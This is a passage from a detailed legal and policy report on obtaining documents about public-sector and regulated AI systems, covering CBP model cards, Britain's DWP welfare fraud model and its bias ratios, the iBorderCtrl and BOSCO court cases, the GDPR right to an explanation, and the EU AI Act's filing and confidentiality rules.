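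Even in the federal courts in Washington, the agency only has to explain logically how release might help someone evade the law. There is no public interest test, so a judge cannot order release on the ground that the public needs to know whether a model is biased. A requester has to argue that the information would not help anyone evade the law, or that the public already knows the technique.

The table applies that test to the usual parts of a model card.

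| Part of the card | What CBP did | What an evader might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Withheld for the commodity model | Almost nothing, since the public knows what the model is for |
| Inputs | Blacked out for the passport model, except on one page | Which details of a forged passport have to agree with each other |
| Type of algorithm | Released on the same page | Very little without the model's settings |
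| Training data | Withheld for the commodity model | Possibly which goods the model has rarely seen |
| Overall performance | Withheld for the passport model | How often the model fails, but not when |
| Performance for each kind of passport, if recorded | Not released | Which passport to forge |

CBP's case for withholding is strong for the last row of the table and weak for the intended use and the overall error rate. A forger could learn nothing about a particular document from an average, but the public could learn a lot about how many travellers are stopped for no reason. CBP would normally have good reason to keep the inputs secret, but it can hardly keep withholding the four it has already released.

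It is also unclear whether CBP compiled the commodity model's card for law enforcement. Customs officers classify goods partly to catch smuggling and false declarations, but also to charge the right duty, which is closer to ordinary tax administration. Courts read "law enforcement" broadly enough to include civil penalties, so CBP would probably pass this test, but it would have to explain how the card relates to enforcement.

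Alex Howard, a transparency advocate, told FedScoop that the redactions looked too broad and might not survive an appeal or a lawsuit. He had expected CBP to claim that the cards contained companies' proprietary information, and he argued that the supplier's name should not be secret. The State Department and the Federal Aviation Administration have released similar specifications for their own systems.

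A lawsuit can narrow claims like CBP's, but it can take years. *American Immigration Lawyers Association v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2020) was decided seven years after the association asked CBP for records on how it inspects and admits travellers. CBP released nearly 400 documents, and by the end the two sides disputed only the Exemption 7(E) redactions in a few dozen of them. The federal district court in Washington ruled partly for each side.

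### Britain's welfare fraud model

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance before their first payment. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests for advances, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP began using a machine-learning model in 2021 to score each request for fraud risk. An official reviews the requests the model rates as high risk, without seeing the score or being told that the model selected them.

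In DWP's annual accounts, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, found the first confirmation that the department was using machine learning in this way. DWP had refused many earlier freedom of information requests, according to the charity's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. In June 2023 a minister told Parliament that the government would not publish the results of its trials because "fraudulent actors" could use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. In July 2024 the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepted much the same argument about DWP's fraud models. Its decision, *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024), let the department withhold what it had not already disclosed, under the exemption for preventing or detecting crime.

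DWP then released an 11-page fairness analysis, dated February 2024, to the Public Law Project. The Guardian reported it on 6 December 2024 (Booth 2024, *Revealed*). DWP's analysts found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred for checks and in how those checks turned out. They saw no "immediate concerns of discrimination", because an official always made the decision. They did not test for differences by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

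According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, DWP blacked out parts of the released copy that showed which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly and how it treated different nationalities. Readers also could not tell whether disabled people were more or less likely than others to face a mistaken check. Officials said they had removed these results to stop people gaming the system.

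Seven months later, DWP published the same kind of results itself. In the meantime, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, had concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that DWP promised in response to publish its analysis of bias.

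DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) assesses the model's fairness on requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It divides each group's rate by a comparison group's rate, so 1 means no difference, and DWP treats ratios below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable. A referral counts as correct if the official refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
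|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

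The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, yet officials were much less likely to find fraud when they checked the older group. The startling figure for people over 65 comes from only 0.1% of the data. Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and referrals were about as likely to be correct for both groups. So for every thousand requests from each group, the model also sent more than twice as many non-UK nationals for checks that found nothing.

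DWP conceded that for some age groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and decided to retrain it. It still described its concerns about unfair treatment as "minimal", partly because a referral typically delayed an approved payment by only one day. But the method treats every refusal as correct, so it cannot detect honest applicants whom officials wrongly turned down.

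Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP tested. DWP could not test the others because too few of the people the model flagged had answered its optional questions about them. It warned that nationality, couple status and reported illness were not substitutes for these characteristics. Access law cannot fill this gap because DWP has no results to release for the untested characteristics.

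In August 2026 the IMA (2026), which monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain, cited DWP's published fairness assessment in its decision on the model.

### Would claimants game the system?

The argument for secrecy is that fraudsters who knew which features the model linked to fraud could write claims that avoided them. This is plausible for features they can change. For example, someone who learnt that the model rated claims with a particular kind of bank account as riskier could open another kind.

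The argument that disclosure would help fraudsters is less convincing for the results that DWP blacked out in 2024. Honest claimants cannot change their age, and a ratio between age groups does not reveal how the model reached any score. An organised gang with stolen identities could choose those of younger people or report an illness. In 2025, DWP nevertheless published the same types of ratio for a later period, so it must have thought the risk tolerable. This makes it hard for DWP to defend the old redactions if someone asks again.

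The argument was examined most fully in a case about other documents. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch asked for DWP's data protection impact assessments on its use of AI against fraud. Organisations use these assessments to identify and reduce the risks of processing people's data. DWP at first refused outright. It released redacted copies in February 2023, after one of the regulator's staff visited to discuss the redactions, and released more during a hearing in May 2024.

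In the redacted assessment covering the advances model, DWP recorded a risk that its historic training data "may contain socially constructed biases". Asked about consulting the people whose data they would use, officials answered that disclosing details of anti-fraud work would help fraudsters. This argument against answering information requests was also their reason for not consulting claimants.

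In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals from the regulator's decisions, let DWP keep the remaining redactions. DWP offered thin evidence that criminals exploit such documents. It cited press releases on two gangs convicted of benefit fraud, but the tribunal found no suggestion in either that the gang had known how DWP processed data. One of the gangs, whose false claims came to £53.9 million, had resubmitted rejected claims until DWP accepted them. The tribunal did not give DWP's opinion significant weight.

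The tribunal still found a real and significant risk. The judge reasoned that criminals would change their methods if they knew which benefits DWP was watching, and that they could combine harmless-looking details from several sources. The exemption has a public interest test, and the tribunal counted DWP's poor public explanation of its data use in favour of release. But it decided that the cost of fraud and the danger to claimants' data outweighed this.

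The ruling gives DWP less support on fairness tests than on fraud controls. The tribunal noted that most of the redacted text did not concern AI, bias or automated decisions, so releasing it would have added little to public understanding of them. It also rejected DWP's claim that officials would write less detailed assessments if they feared disclosure. The judge thought much of the material should never have been in the assessments, and that DWP had mixed it in so thoroughly that nobody could sensibly separate it. As with incident reports, separate fields would have made partial release easier.

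The tribunal had to weigh the public interest as it stood in May 2022, when DWP first refused, but anyone who asks today can use newer evidence. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP's top official has since told Parliament that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years. That limits how much the public would lose if fraudsters learnt to avoid it, though DWP says its wider controls have prevented far more fraud.

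Officials lose disclosure disputes when the harm they predict is too remote. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) covers a request to Britain's tax authority, HMRC, about whether staff who check research tax credits used chatbots such as ChatGPT. HMRC first admitted holding relevant information, then refused to confirm or deny it. The tribunal ordered HMRC to confirm or deny that it held the information. Spain's Supreme Court went further in 2025 and ordered the release of welfare software's source code, but that program applied fixed eligibility rules and did not predict fraud.

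### What agencies publish without a request

US agencies must list their uses of AI every year, a requirement that began with a 2020 executive order and that Congress later put into law. The White House budget office's combined list for 2025 contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article reports a 105% rise since 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a rise of nearly 70%, probably because agencies added to the 2024 list after it first appeared. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's count, for example, rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects.

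A public inventory can weaken an agency's claim of secrecy. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent, lists a Passport Anomaly Model among its 238 AI uses for 2025. CBP therefore could not refuse to confirm that the model exists. But the entries contain much less than a model card. Contractors supplied most of the tools on the department's 2024 list, and only 16% of those entries included any performance information (New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*).

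The lists leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the Justice Department admits to withholding some information from its own entries (FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*). In February 2025, Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had at first omitted 66 uses, including a facial recognition system for immigration enforcement.

Agencies can also remove what they have published. In 2026 CBP withdrew the "high-impact" label, which triggers extra safety checks, from a mobile identity tool for travellers. It gave no justification and deleted the risk management entries it had already filled in, FedScoop reports. A requester could ask for the deleted entries under FOIA, and CBP would struggle to argue that they were too sensitive to release.

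FOIA requests may also reveal little about agencies that report no AI use. The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, stated on its website that it had identified no uses of AI. When Raw Story asked for its AI records, the bank took nearly ten months to send 136 pages, 62 of them fully redacted. It claimed Exemption 5's privilege for internal deliberations even for an IT modernisation strategy.

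Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. It dates from 2021, and in February 2024 the government made it mandatory for its departments. They must complete a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts directly with people. Trendall counted 125 published records in April 2026, 12 of them from DWP. All but nine had appeared since the start of 2025.

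In January 2025 someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a list of the tools for which it planned to publish records. DWP refused because it intended to publish the records eventually. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2025) ordered it to release the list within 30 days. The request was only for names, some of the tools were already in use, and DWP had set no date for publication.

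The record for the advances model finally appeared in December 2025. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, 17 fields contain only a note that the department has withheld the answer under the crime exemption. They include the model's name and version, its architecture, how often DWP uses it, the amount of training data and the data-sharing arrangements. A fraudster might well learn something from the data-sharing arrangements, but it is much harder to see the danger in disclosing a version number, or how often DWP uses the model when the same record states that the department paid 1.4 million advances in a year. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* criticises DWP for withholding some details it used to disclose.

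The standard uses the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions but not its enforcement. It is government policy, not yet law, and a reader who thinks a field should not be blank has nobody to complain to. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework". A reader can instead ask DWP for the contents of the blank fields under the Act, and the regulator can review a refusal.

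## European courts on AI files: iBorderCtrl and BOSCO

DWP argued that fraudsters would learn from the text it redacted. Public bodies in two other European cases relied mainly on other grounds. An EU research agency withheld documents about an automated lie detector to protect the organisations developing it. A Spanish ministry withheld the source code of a program that decides who gets cheaper electricity, because the state owned the copyright and hackers might exploit the code. The EU courts let the agency keep much of its file secret, while Spain's Supreme Court ordered the ministry to hand over the code.

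### The lie detector file

The iBorderCtrl project tested technology for checking travellers at the EU's external borders. Its most controversial tool was a "video lie detector", software that would look for signs of deceit in travellers' faces as they answered questions on a webcam before the trip. The EU paid about €4.5 million towards the project, according to *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research* by Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later became a member of the European Parliament.

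In April 2016 the European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages EU research grants, signed the grant agreement for iBorderCtrl with a consortium that would run the project for 36 months from that September. On 5 November 2018 Breyer asked the European Commission for the documents on the project's authorisation and those the consortium had produced since. The Commission passed the request to REA, which refused most of it, citing commercial interests and the privacy of people working on the project. When Breyer asked for a review, he agreed that REA could black out names, so only the commercial objection remained. REA released parts of a few more documents on 17 January 2019, and Breyer sued in March.

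The EU General Court's judgment of 15 December 2021, *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)*, lists 15 project documents and REA's position on each. The table groups the documents and adds the authorisation papers, which REA had ignored.

| Documents | REA's position | The court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics adviser's first report; paper on profiling and the risk of stigmatising people; review of EU law and ethics | Refused as evaluations of the project's tools and methods | REA must release the parts outside the commercial exemption |
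| Document about the ethics adviser | Refused as the adviser's data | REA must release it |
| Requirements analysis; system architecture | Refused as technical solutions | REA must release the parts outside the exemption |
| Specifications of the data collection devices | Released in part | REA must release more |
| Two publicity plans | Released in part | REA may keep the redactions |
| Quality plan; two progress reports; two annual reports | Refused as project management or technical progress | REA may withhold them |
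| Yearly communication report | Already public | No dispute |
| Documents on the project's authorisation | No answer | REA must answer |

None of the titles mentions accuracy. The consortium most likely reported the lie detector's accuracy in its progress and annual reports, none of which was released.

REA argued that Breyer had dropped his request for the authorisation papers because he did not name them again when he asked for a review. The court found that his second letter referred to the first and gave up only the names. REA also could not rely on his freedom to file a new request, because an agency that ignores part of a request has not refused it, which leaves the requester without a decision to challenge. Requesters can guard against this by listing each category they want and checking that the reply covers all of them. Authorisation papers are worth requesting because they may show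 why officials thought a lie detector merited public funding.

### A confidential label and the contents behind it

The consortium had marked most of the documents confidential. Under the grant agreement, both sides had to protect such material during the 36-month project and for four years afterwards. The regulation on Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, also required confidentiality. REA argued that these rules gave the documents extra protection, and that researchers might stop joining EU projects if an access request could expose their ideas. Breyer replied that a contract cannot override the access regulation.

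The court accepted part of each argument. Neither regulation takes priority over the other, so an agency has to apply them compatibly. REA was right to take the confidential label into account, but it still had to test the documents against the commercial exemption. In court, REA also relied on a general presumption that all the labelled documents were secret. The judges rejected this because REA had examined the documents individually when it made its decision. They did not decide whether another agency could use such a presumption from the start. That question could arise again under the EU AI Act, which has its own secrecy rules for developers' filings.

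The judges ordered REA to give them the full documents, which Breyer did not see, so they could check the agency's claims against the text. They then separated general information from the consortium's own know-how, passage by passage. A discussion of whether EU law permits automated lie detection, or of how profiling can stigmatise people, does not reveal how the consortium's tools work, but an evaluation of those tools may. EU Reporter's *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, which carries Breyer's side's account of the ruling, similarly reports that REA had to publish the general ethical and legal evaluations but could keep the project-specific assessments and the results secret.

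This division protects the consortium's engineering, but it also keeps secret what travellers would most want to read. Any competent lawyer could write about lie detectors in general, but only the project's ethics adviser had examined this one. If the adviser had warned that the software misread nervous people, that warning might stay secret because it was specific to the project, even though a rival could do little with it. The European Ombudsman's view that companies have no legitimate interest in hiding defects would help a requester only if they could show that such a warning existed.

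### Why the public interest did not open the rest

Breyer also argued that an overriding public interest required the release of even commercially sensitive text, because the public had paid for the research and needed to debate its ethics before any border force adopted the technology. The court agreed that the public has an interest in an informed debate about whether such technology is desirable and deserves public funds. But it held that the EU's research rules already served that interest by requiring grant holders to disseminate their results. It also gave weight to iBorderCtrl's status as a research project with no plan for immediate use at borders. According to EU Reporter, scientific publications were due within four years.

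The weakness in this reasoning is that the grant holders decide how to present their results. A consortium has little reason to publish its ethics adviser's objections, and if public debate begins four years later, the technology may already have been sold. REA's point that the project did not aim to build a working system for real customers makes public debate less urgent, but it also makes the predicted commercial harm more remote.

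Campaigners nevertheless welcomed the ruling. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, published *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, which quotes the lawyer Petra Molnar. She argued that the case showed a need for stricter governance of such experiments.

Breyer appealed, and on 7 September 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on the public interest question. It dismissed the appeal, so REA did not have to release anything further. *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm De Bandt, covers that judgment. Patrick Breyer writes in *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* that the first judgment had already forced the release of many project documents, some in full and others with redactions. He posted them on his website the same day.

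Someone who asked for the remaining passages today would have a stronger case. The grant agreement's four-year secrecy period ended on 31 August 2023, a week before the appeal judgment, but the courts were reviewing REA's January 2019 decision. The EU's five-year presumption of commercial sensitivity has now expired too. The General Court confirmed that anyone may ask again for documents an institution has refused, and that the institution must then consider whether the law or the facts have changed.

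### BOSCO: seven years from request to judgment

Spanish households classed as "vulnerable" get a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. The rules set it at 35%, or 50% for those in severe need. Most of these households qualify by income, and the income limit is higher if, for example, a member has a disability or has suffered gender-based violence. Large families and pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever they earn.

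The ministry responsible for energy put BOSCO into service in November 2017 to check these conditions. An electricity supplier enters the applicant's details, and the program checks them against official records and reports to the supplier whether the applicant qualifies. The supplier must follow that result. The program gives a reason when it cannot complete the check, but not when it finds that the applicant does not qualify.

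On 17 September 2018, Civio, a nonprofit foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions, asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, its source code, the results of the tests that compared it with the specification, and any other document that would explain how it worked. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the dispute, lists these requests. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain, and Civio complained to the national transparency council.

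The ministry then argued that disclosure would endanger national and public security, put applicants' personal data at risk, and let others use the code to copy a program that the state had paid to develop. It also argued that source code was not "public information", because a program is neither content nor a document.

In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, because it accepted that copyright protected it. It found that the ministry had offered little argument for its security claims and that a specification contains no data about applicants. Civio received a "functional analysis", which describes what the program does and how, and "test cases", which show how it should respond to different kinds of applicant.

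Civio went to court to obtain BOSCO's code. It said it had found errors, such as the program refusing widows who qualified and asking large families for consent the rules did not require, and that it needed the code to find out whether there were more.

A Madrid court ruled against Civio in December 2021. The judge thought that the two released documents explained the program well enough, and that anyone BOSCO turned down could challenge the decision itself. The court also relied on a government IT official's warning that an attacker who studied the code might find a flaw nobody else knew about, which the ministry's security staff would struggle to detect. The attacker might then reach databases that record who is disabled or has suffered gender-based violence. The court's other technical evidence was advice from the National Cryptologic Centre, part of Spain's intelligence service, that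 publishing any program's source code makes its weaknesses more dangerous.

In its closing arguments, Civio had also asked for only the part of the code that decides who qualifies. The judge refused to consider this because Civio had not raised it earlier. The National High Court upheld the ruling in April 2024, and in November the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) accused the government of using intellectual property as an excuse. The transparency council, whose 2019 decision was under review, withdrew from the case. It had changed its position and by 2024 was ruling in favour of access to public algorithms.

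### How the Supreme Court answered copyright and security

The Tribunal Supremo ruled on 11 September 2025 that BOSCO is a computer program and that the state owns the copyright in it. The court rejected Civio's argument that BOSCO was in effect a regulation written in code, which would have excluded it from copyright under Spanish law.

However, Spain's transparency law allows an exemption only where it is justified and proportionate, after an authority has weighed the interests in the particular case. The judges found little for copyright to protect here. Copyright mainly exists to reward creators and let them recover their investment, but the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty and was not competing in a market. The court also suggested that the ministry could reduce the risk of copying by attaching conditions, such as a ban on sharing or reusing the code without permission,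 a signed undertaking, or a duty of confidentiality.

The judges found the security objection harder to answer because they could not reopen the lower courts' factual finding that disclosure increased the risk, though they could still decide its legal consequences. The Cryptologic Centre had described a risk common to all software. If that were enough to justify refusal, officials could withhold the code of every public program, and an exemption that parliament had made conditional would become absolute. The lower courts had also failed to weigh the risk against the benefits of access.

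The judges did that weighing themselves. They reasoned that outside scrutiny can improve security, since independent readers find flaws and programmers take more care when they expect others to read their code. Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, despite similar risks. BOSCO's code contained no personal data, and any danger to applicants' records was indirect and limited to one narrow program, which the state's lawyer had described as merely auxiliary. The ministry had cited other exemptions, including those for inspections and economic policy, but nobody had explained how they applied.

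The arguments for access to the code were unusually strong. BOSCO itself makes the decision, as Spain's data protection agency had concluded in 2024. The program gives no reasons for a rejection, so a person who loses the discount cannot easily see a mistake, and one error in the code affects everyone in the same position. No independent authority supervised programs of this kind. The judges concluded that a description of what BOSCO is supposed to do could not prove that it does so, and that Civio needed the code to check whether the program followed the law.

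The court ordered the state to give Civio access to BOSCO's source code. It did not order publication, and conditions like those it suggested could stop Civio from posting the code online. Civio could presumably still report any errors it found, which would help most applicants more than the code itself, since few of them could read it.

### What separates the two cases

Both iBorderCtrl's lie detector and BOSCO assess people, but BOSCO was already being used to decide whether poor households received money. REA told the General Court that only border guards and project staff could take part in iBorderCtrl's pilot tests. Breyer disputed this, and the court admitted his evidence. Even on his account, the project did not decide who could enter the EU. The court's reasons for postponing the debate would be much weaker once a border force used the software on real travellers.

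Ownership also mattered, because REA was protecting information that companies and researchers might later exploit, whereas the Spanish state was protecting its own software. The BOSCO judgment is therefore less useful against an authority that has bought its software from a supplier. The supplier would have a market to defend, and the commercial exemption would be relevant as well as copyright. The judges' points about unexplained decisions and repeated errors would still apply, as would their suggestion of conditional access.

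The two laws also place the burden on different parties. Breyer had to show a public interest strong enough to override the consortium's interests, whereas a Spanish authority has to show that withholding is proportionate. Breyer might have obtained more under the Spanish rule, but probably not the system architecture.

The kind of software matters at least as much. BOSCO turns published rules into instructions, so a reader can check its code against the law, and a dishonest applicant learns nothing from it that isn't already in the regulations. With a machine-learning system such as Britain's welfare model, there is no published rule to check the code against. Its errors would show up more in its results for different groups of people than in its code, and the argument that disclosure helps people evade checks is stronger.

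Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, says the judgment consolidates algorithmic transparency in Spain. That description is fair for programs that apply legal criteria, but the judges were cautious about going further, holding that transparency "may require" access to source code in some cases.

### Trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation

Neither Breyer nor Civio could have used access-to-information law to get a private company's files. EU data protection law gives a narrower right that does apply to companies, and the Court of Justice explained the limits of that right in a case about a phone contract.

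A phone operator refused an Austrian woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its assessment, but the agency said its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

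An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision too. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the data about her, the formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much disclosure the GDPR required, and whether a trade secret could limit it.

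In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither the formula alone, which she could not understand, nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

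The court held that a company cannot decide for itself to withhold an explanation because it would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The GDPR does not permit such a rule, because EU law requires the interests to be weighed case by case. Under SB 53, by contrast, readers cannot contest a developer's redactions.

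The GDPR right to an explanation serves a different purpose from the right Civio won. CK needed to understand a single decision well enough to contest it, and source code would have been of little use to her. Civio wanted to know whether a program applied the law correctly to everyone, which no individual explanation could establish. The Spanish judges noted that the GDPR's duty to explain does not require disclosure of source code but does not rule it out.

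The GDPR right also covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking. It would help someone denied credit or a benefit by a program, but not a researcher who wanted a chatbot's safety tests. It does not give the public access to the company's secrets either. Once the data protection authority holds a disputed formula, a journalist could in principle request it under national access law, but the GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy about confidential information they receive at work.

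## The EU AI Act: what developers must file and who may see it

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will give officials many more documents than Breyer or Civio asked for. It regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its confidentiality clause, Article 78, does not mention the EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001. The EU courts do not yet seem to have ruled on how the two apply together.

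### The filings and their dates

Most of the filings for high-risk systems do not exist yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties from August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

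| Document | Who receives it | What the public gets without asking | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for a high-risk system | National regulators, on request; certification bodies | Nothing | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Registration of a high-risk system | The Commission, which runs the database | The entry, unless it concerns policing, migration or border control | As above |
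| Serious incident report on a high-risk system | A national regulator, or the AI Office for some systems | Nothing | As above |
| Documentation for a general-purpose model | The AI Office and national regulators, on request; a separate version for companies that build on the model | A summary of the training content | August 2025 |
| Safety report on one of the most capable models | The AI Office | A shortened version, in some cases | August 2025 |
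| Serious incident report on one of those models | The AI Office and, where applicable, national regulators | Nothing | August 2025 |

The technical documentation is the fullest account of a high-risk system, covering its design, data, testing and risk controls. The developer must keep it for ten years but does not routinely send it to a regulator. Certification bodies, most of which are private companies, see it only where the Act requires outside certification. The public cannot request it under access-to-information law until an official obtains a copy.

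The Omnibus may result in public bodies holding more of these files. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can now ask the national AI regulator for any documentation they need, and that regulator must obtain it from the developer if necessary. Journalists have no such power, but they can request the copy afterwards under national access law.

The database is open to anyone, but systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that holds fewer details and that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read. If a border force adopted a lie detector like iBorderCtrl's, its entry would belong in the closed section.

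Some companies will decide that their system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. They must still register the system, but the Omnibus removed two items from the registration entry, including a short summary of the company's reasons. The company must still write a full assessment, which a national authority can request. An outsider who doubts the company's conclusion therefore depends on a regulator having requested the assessment.

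Developers may never have to produce these files for a system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its developers and users must comply by August 2030.

Under Article 73, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the regulator of the country where it happened. It normally has 15 days, but ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A single death or serious injury counts as a serious incident, as does a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, so the definition is far wider than SB 53's. Under the Omnibus, some of these reports go to the AI Office instead, chiefly those about systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The AI Office must then pass the relevant information to the regulator in the country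 where the developer or its legal representative is based.

Two access laws would then cover the same incident. If the developer's EU base is in Dublin, a requester could ask the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001 and the Irish regulator under Ireland's Freedom of Information Act, which has a public interest test for commercially sensitive information. But Article 78's confidentiality rules bind both offices.

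### Safety reports under the Code of Practice

Under Article 53, regulators can demand the full technical documentation for a general-purpose model, companies that build on the model get the information they need to use it lawfully, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Margoni and King (2026) call this a "tiered transparency architecture". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains how developers can meet their duties to regulators and business customers, and encourages them to consider publishing part of the documentation.

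Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act leaves most of the detail to the voluntary Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply.

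In the safety and security chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), signatories promise to write a Model Report for each such model before putting it on the market. The report resembles a safety case more than a system card, because the company must justify why the risks are acceptable, state its safety margins and name the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also include:

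- the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the company gives the model;
- all test results relevant to the systemic risks, with the methods and scoring;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the limitations of the safeguards;
- a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, within the limits of existing confidentiality agreements.

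A company must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version immediately. Companies must normally send updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

The Code requires a company to give the AI Office "access" to the report, through a public link or a secure channel, but does not explicitly require the company to send a file. If officials read the report on the company's server and saved no copy, the Commission could say that it held no document. A requester should therefore also ask for the officials' notes and assessments.

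The Code's publication duty is much weaker. Signatories must publish summaries of their safety framework and Model Reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. A company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective if published. It need not publish a Model Report summary if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

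Unlike SB 53, the Code does not require a company to explain its redactions. But the European regulator receives the full text, which California never collects, so a requester in Europe can ask a public body for the redacted parts.

The Code also requires more detailed incident reports than California does. They cover the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the company's response and a root cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguard that failed. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category might well cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

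### Article 78, clause by clause

Article 78(1) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national regulators, certification bodies and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. This is meant to protect five listed interests: (a) intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code; (b) the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits; (c) public and national security; (d) criminal and administrative proceedings; and (e) classified information.

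Two phrases in paragraph 1 help requesters. Officials must respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law". That law includes the laws on access to documents. Point (a) also makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects people who disclose a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest or to exercise their freedom of expression and information. The directive's preamble lists Regulation 1049/2001 among the rules it leaves unaffected.

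Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, must protect it against intruders and must delete it once they no longer need it. Someone who waits for the commercial sensitivity of a Model Report's test samples to fade before requesting them may therefore find that the institution has lawfully deleted them.

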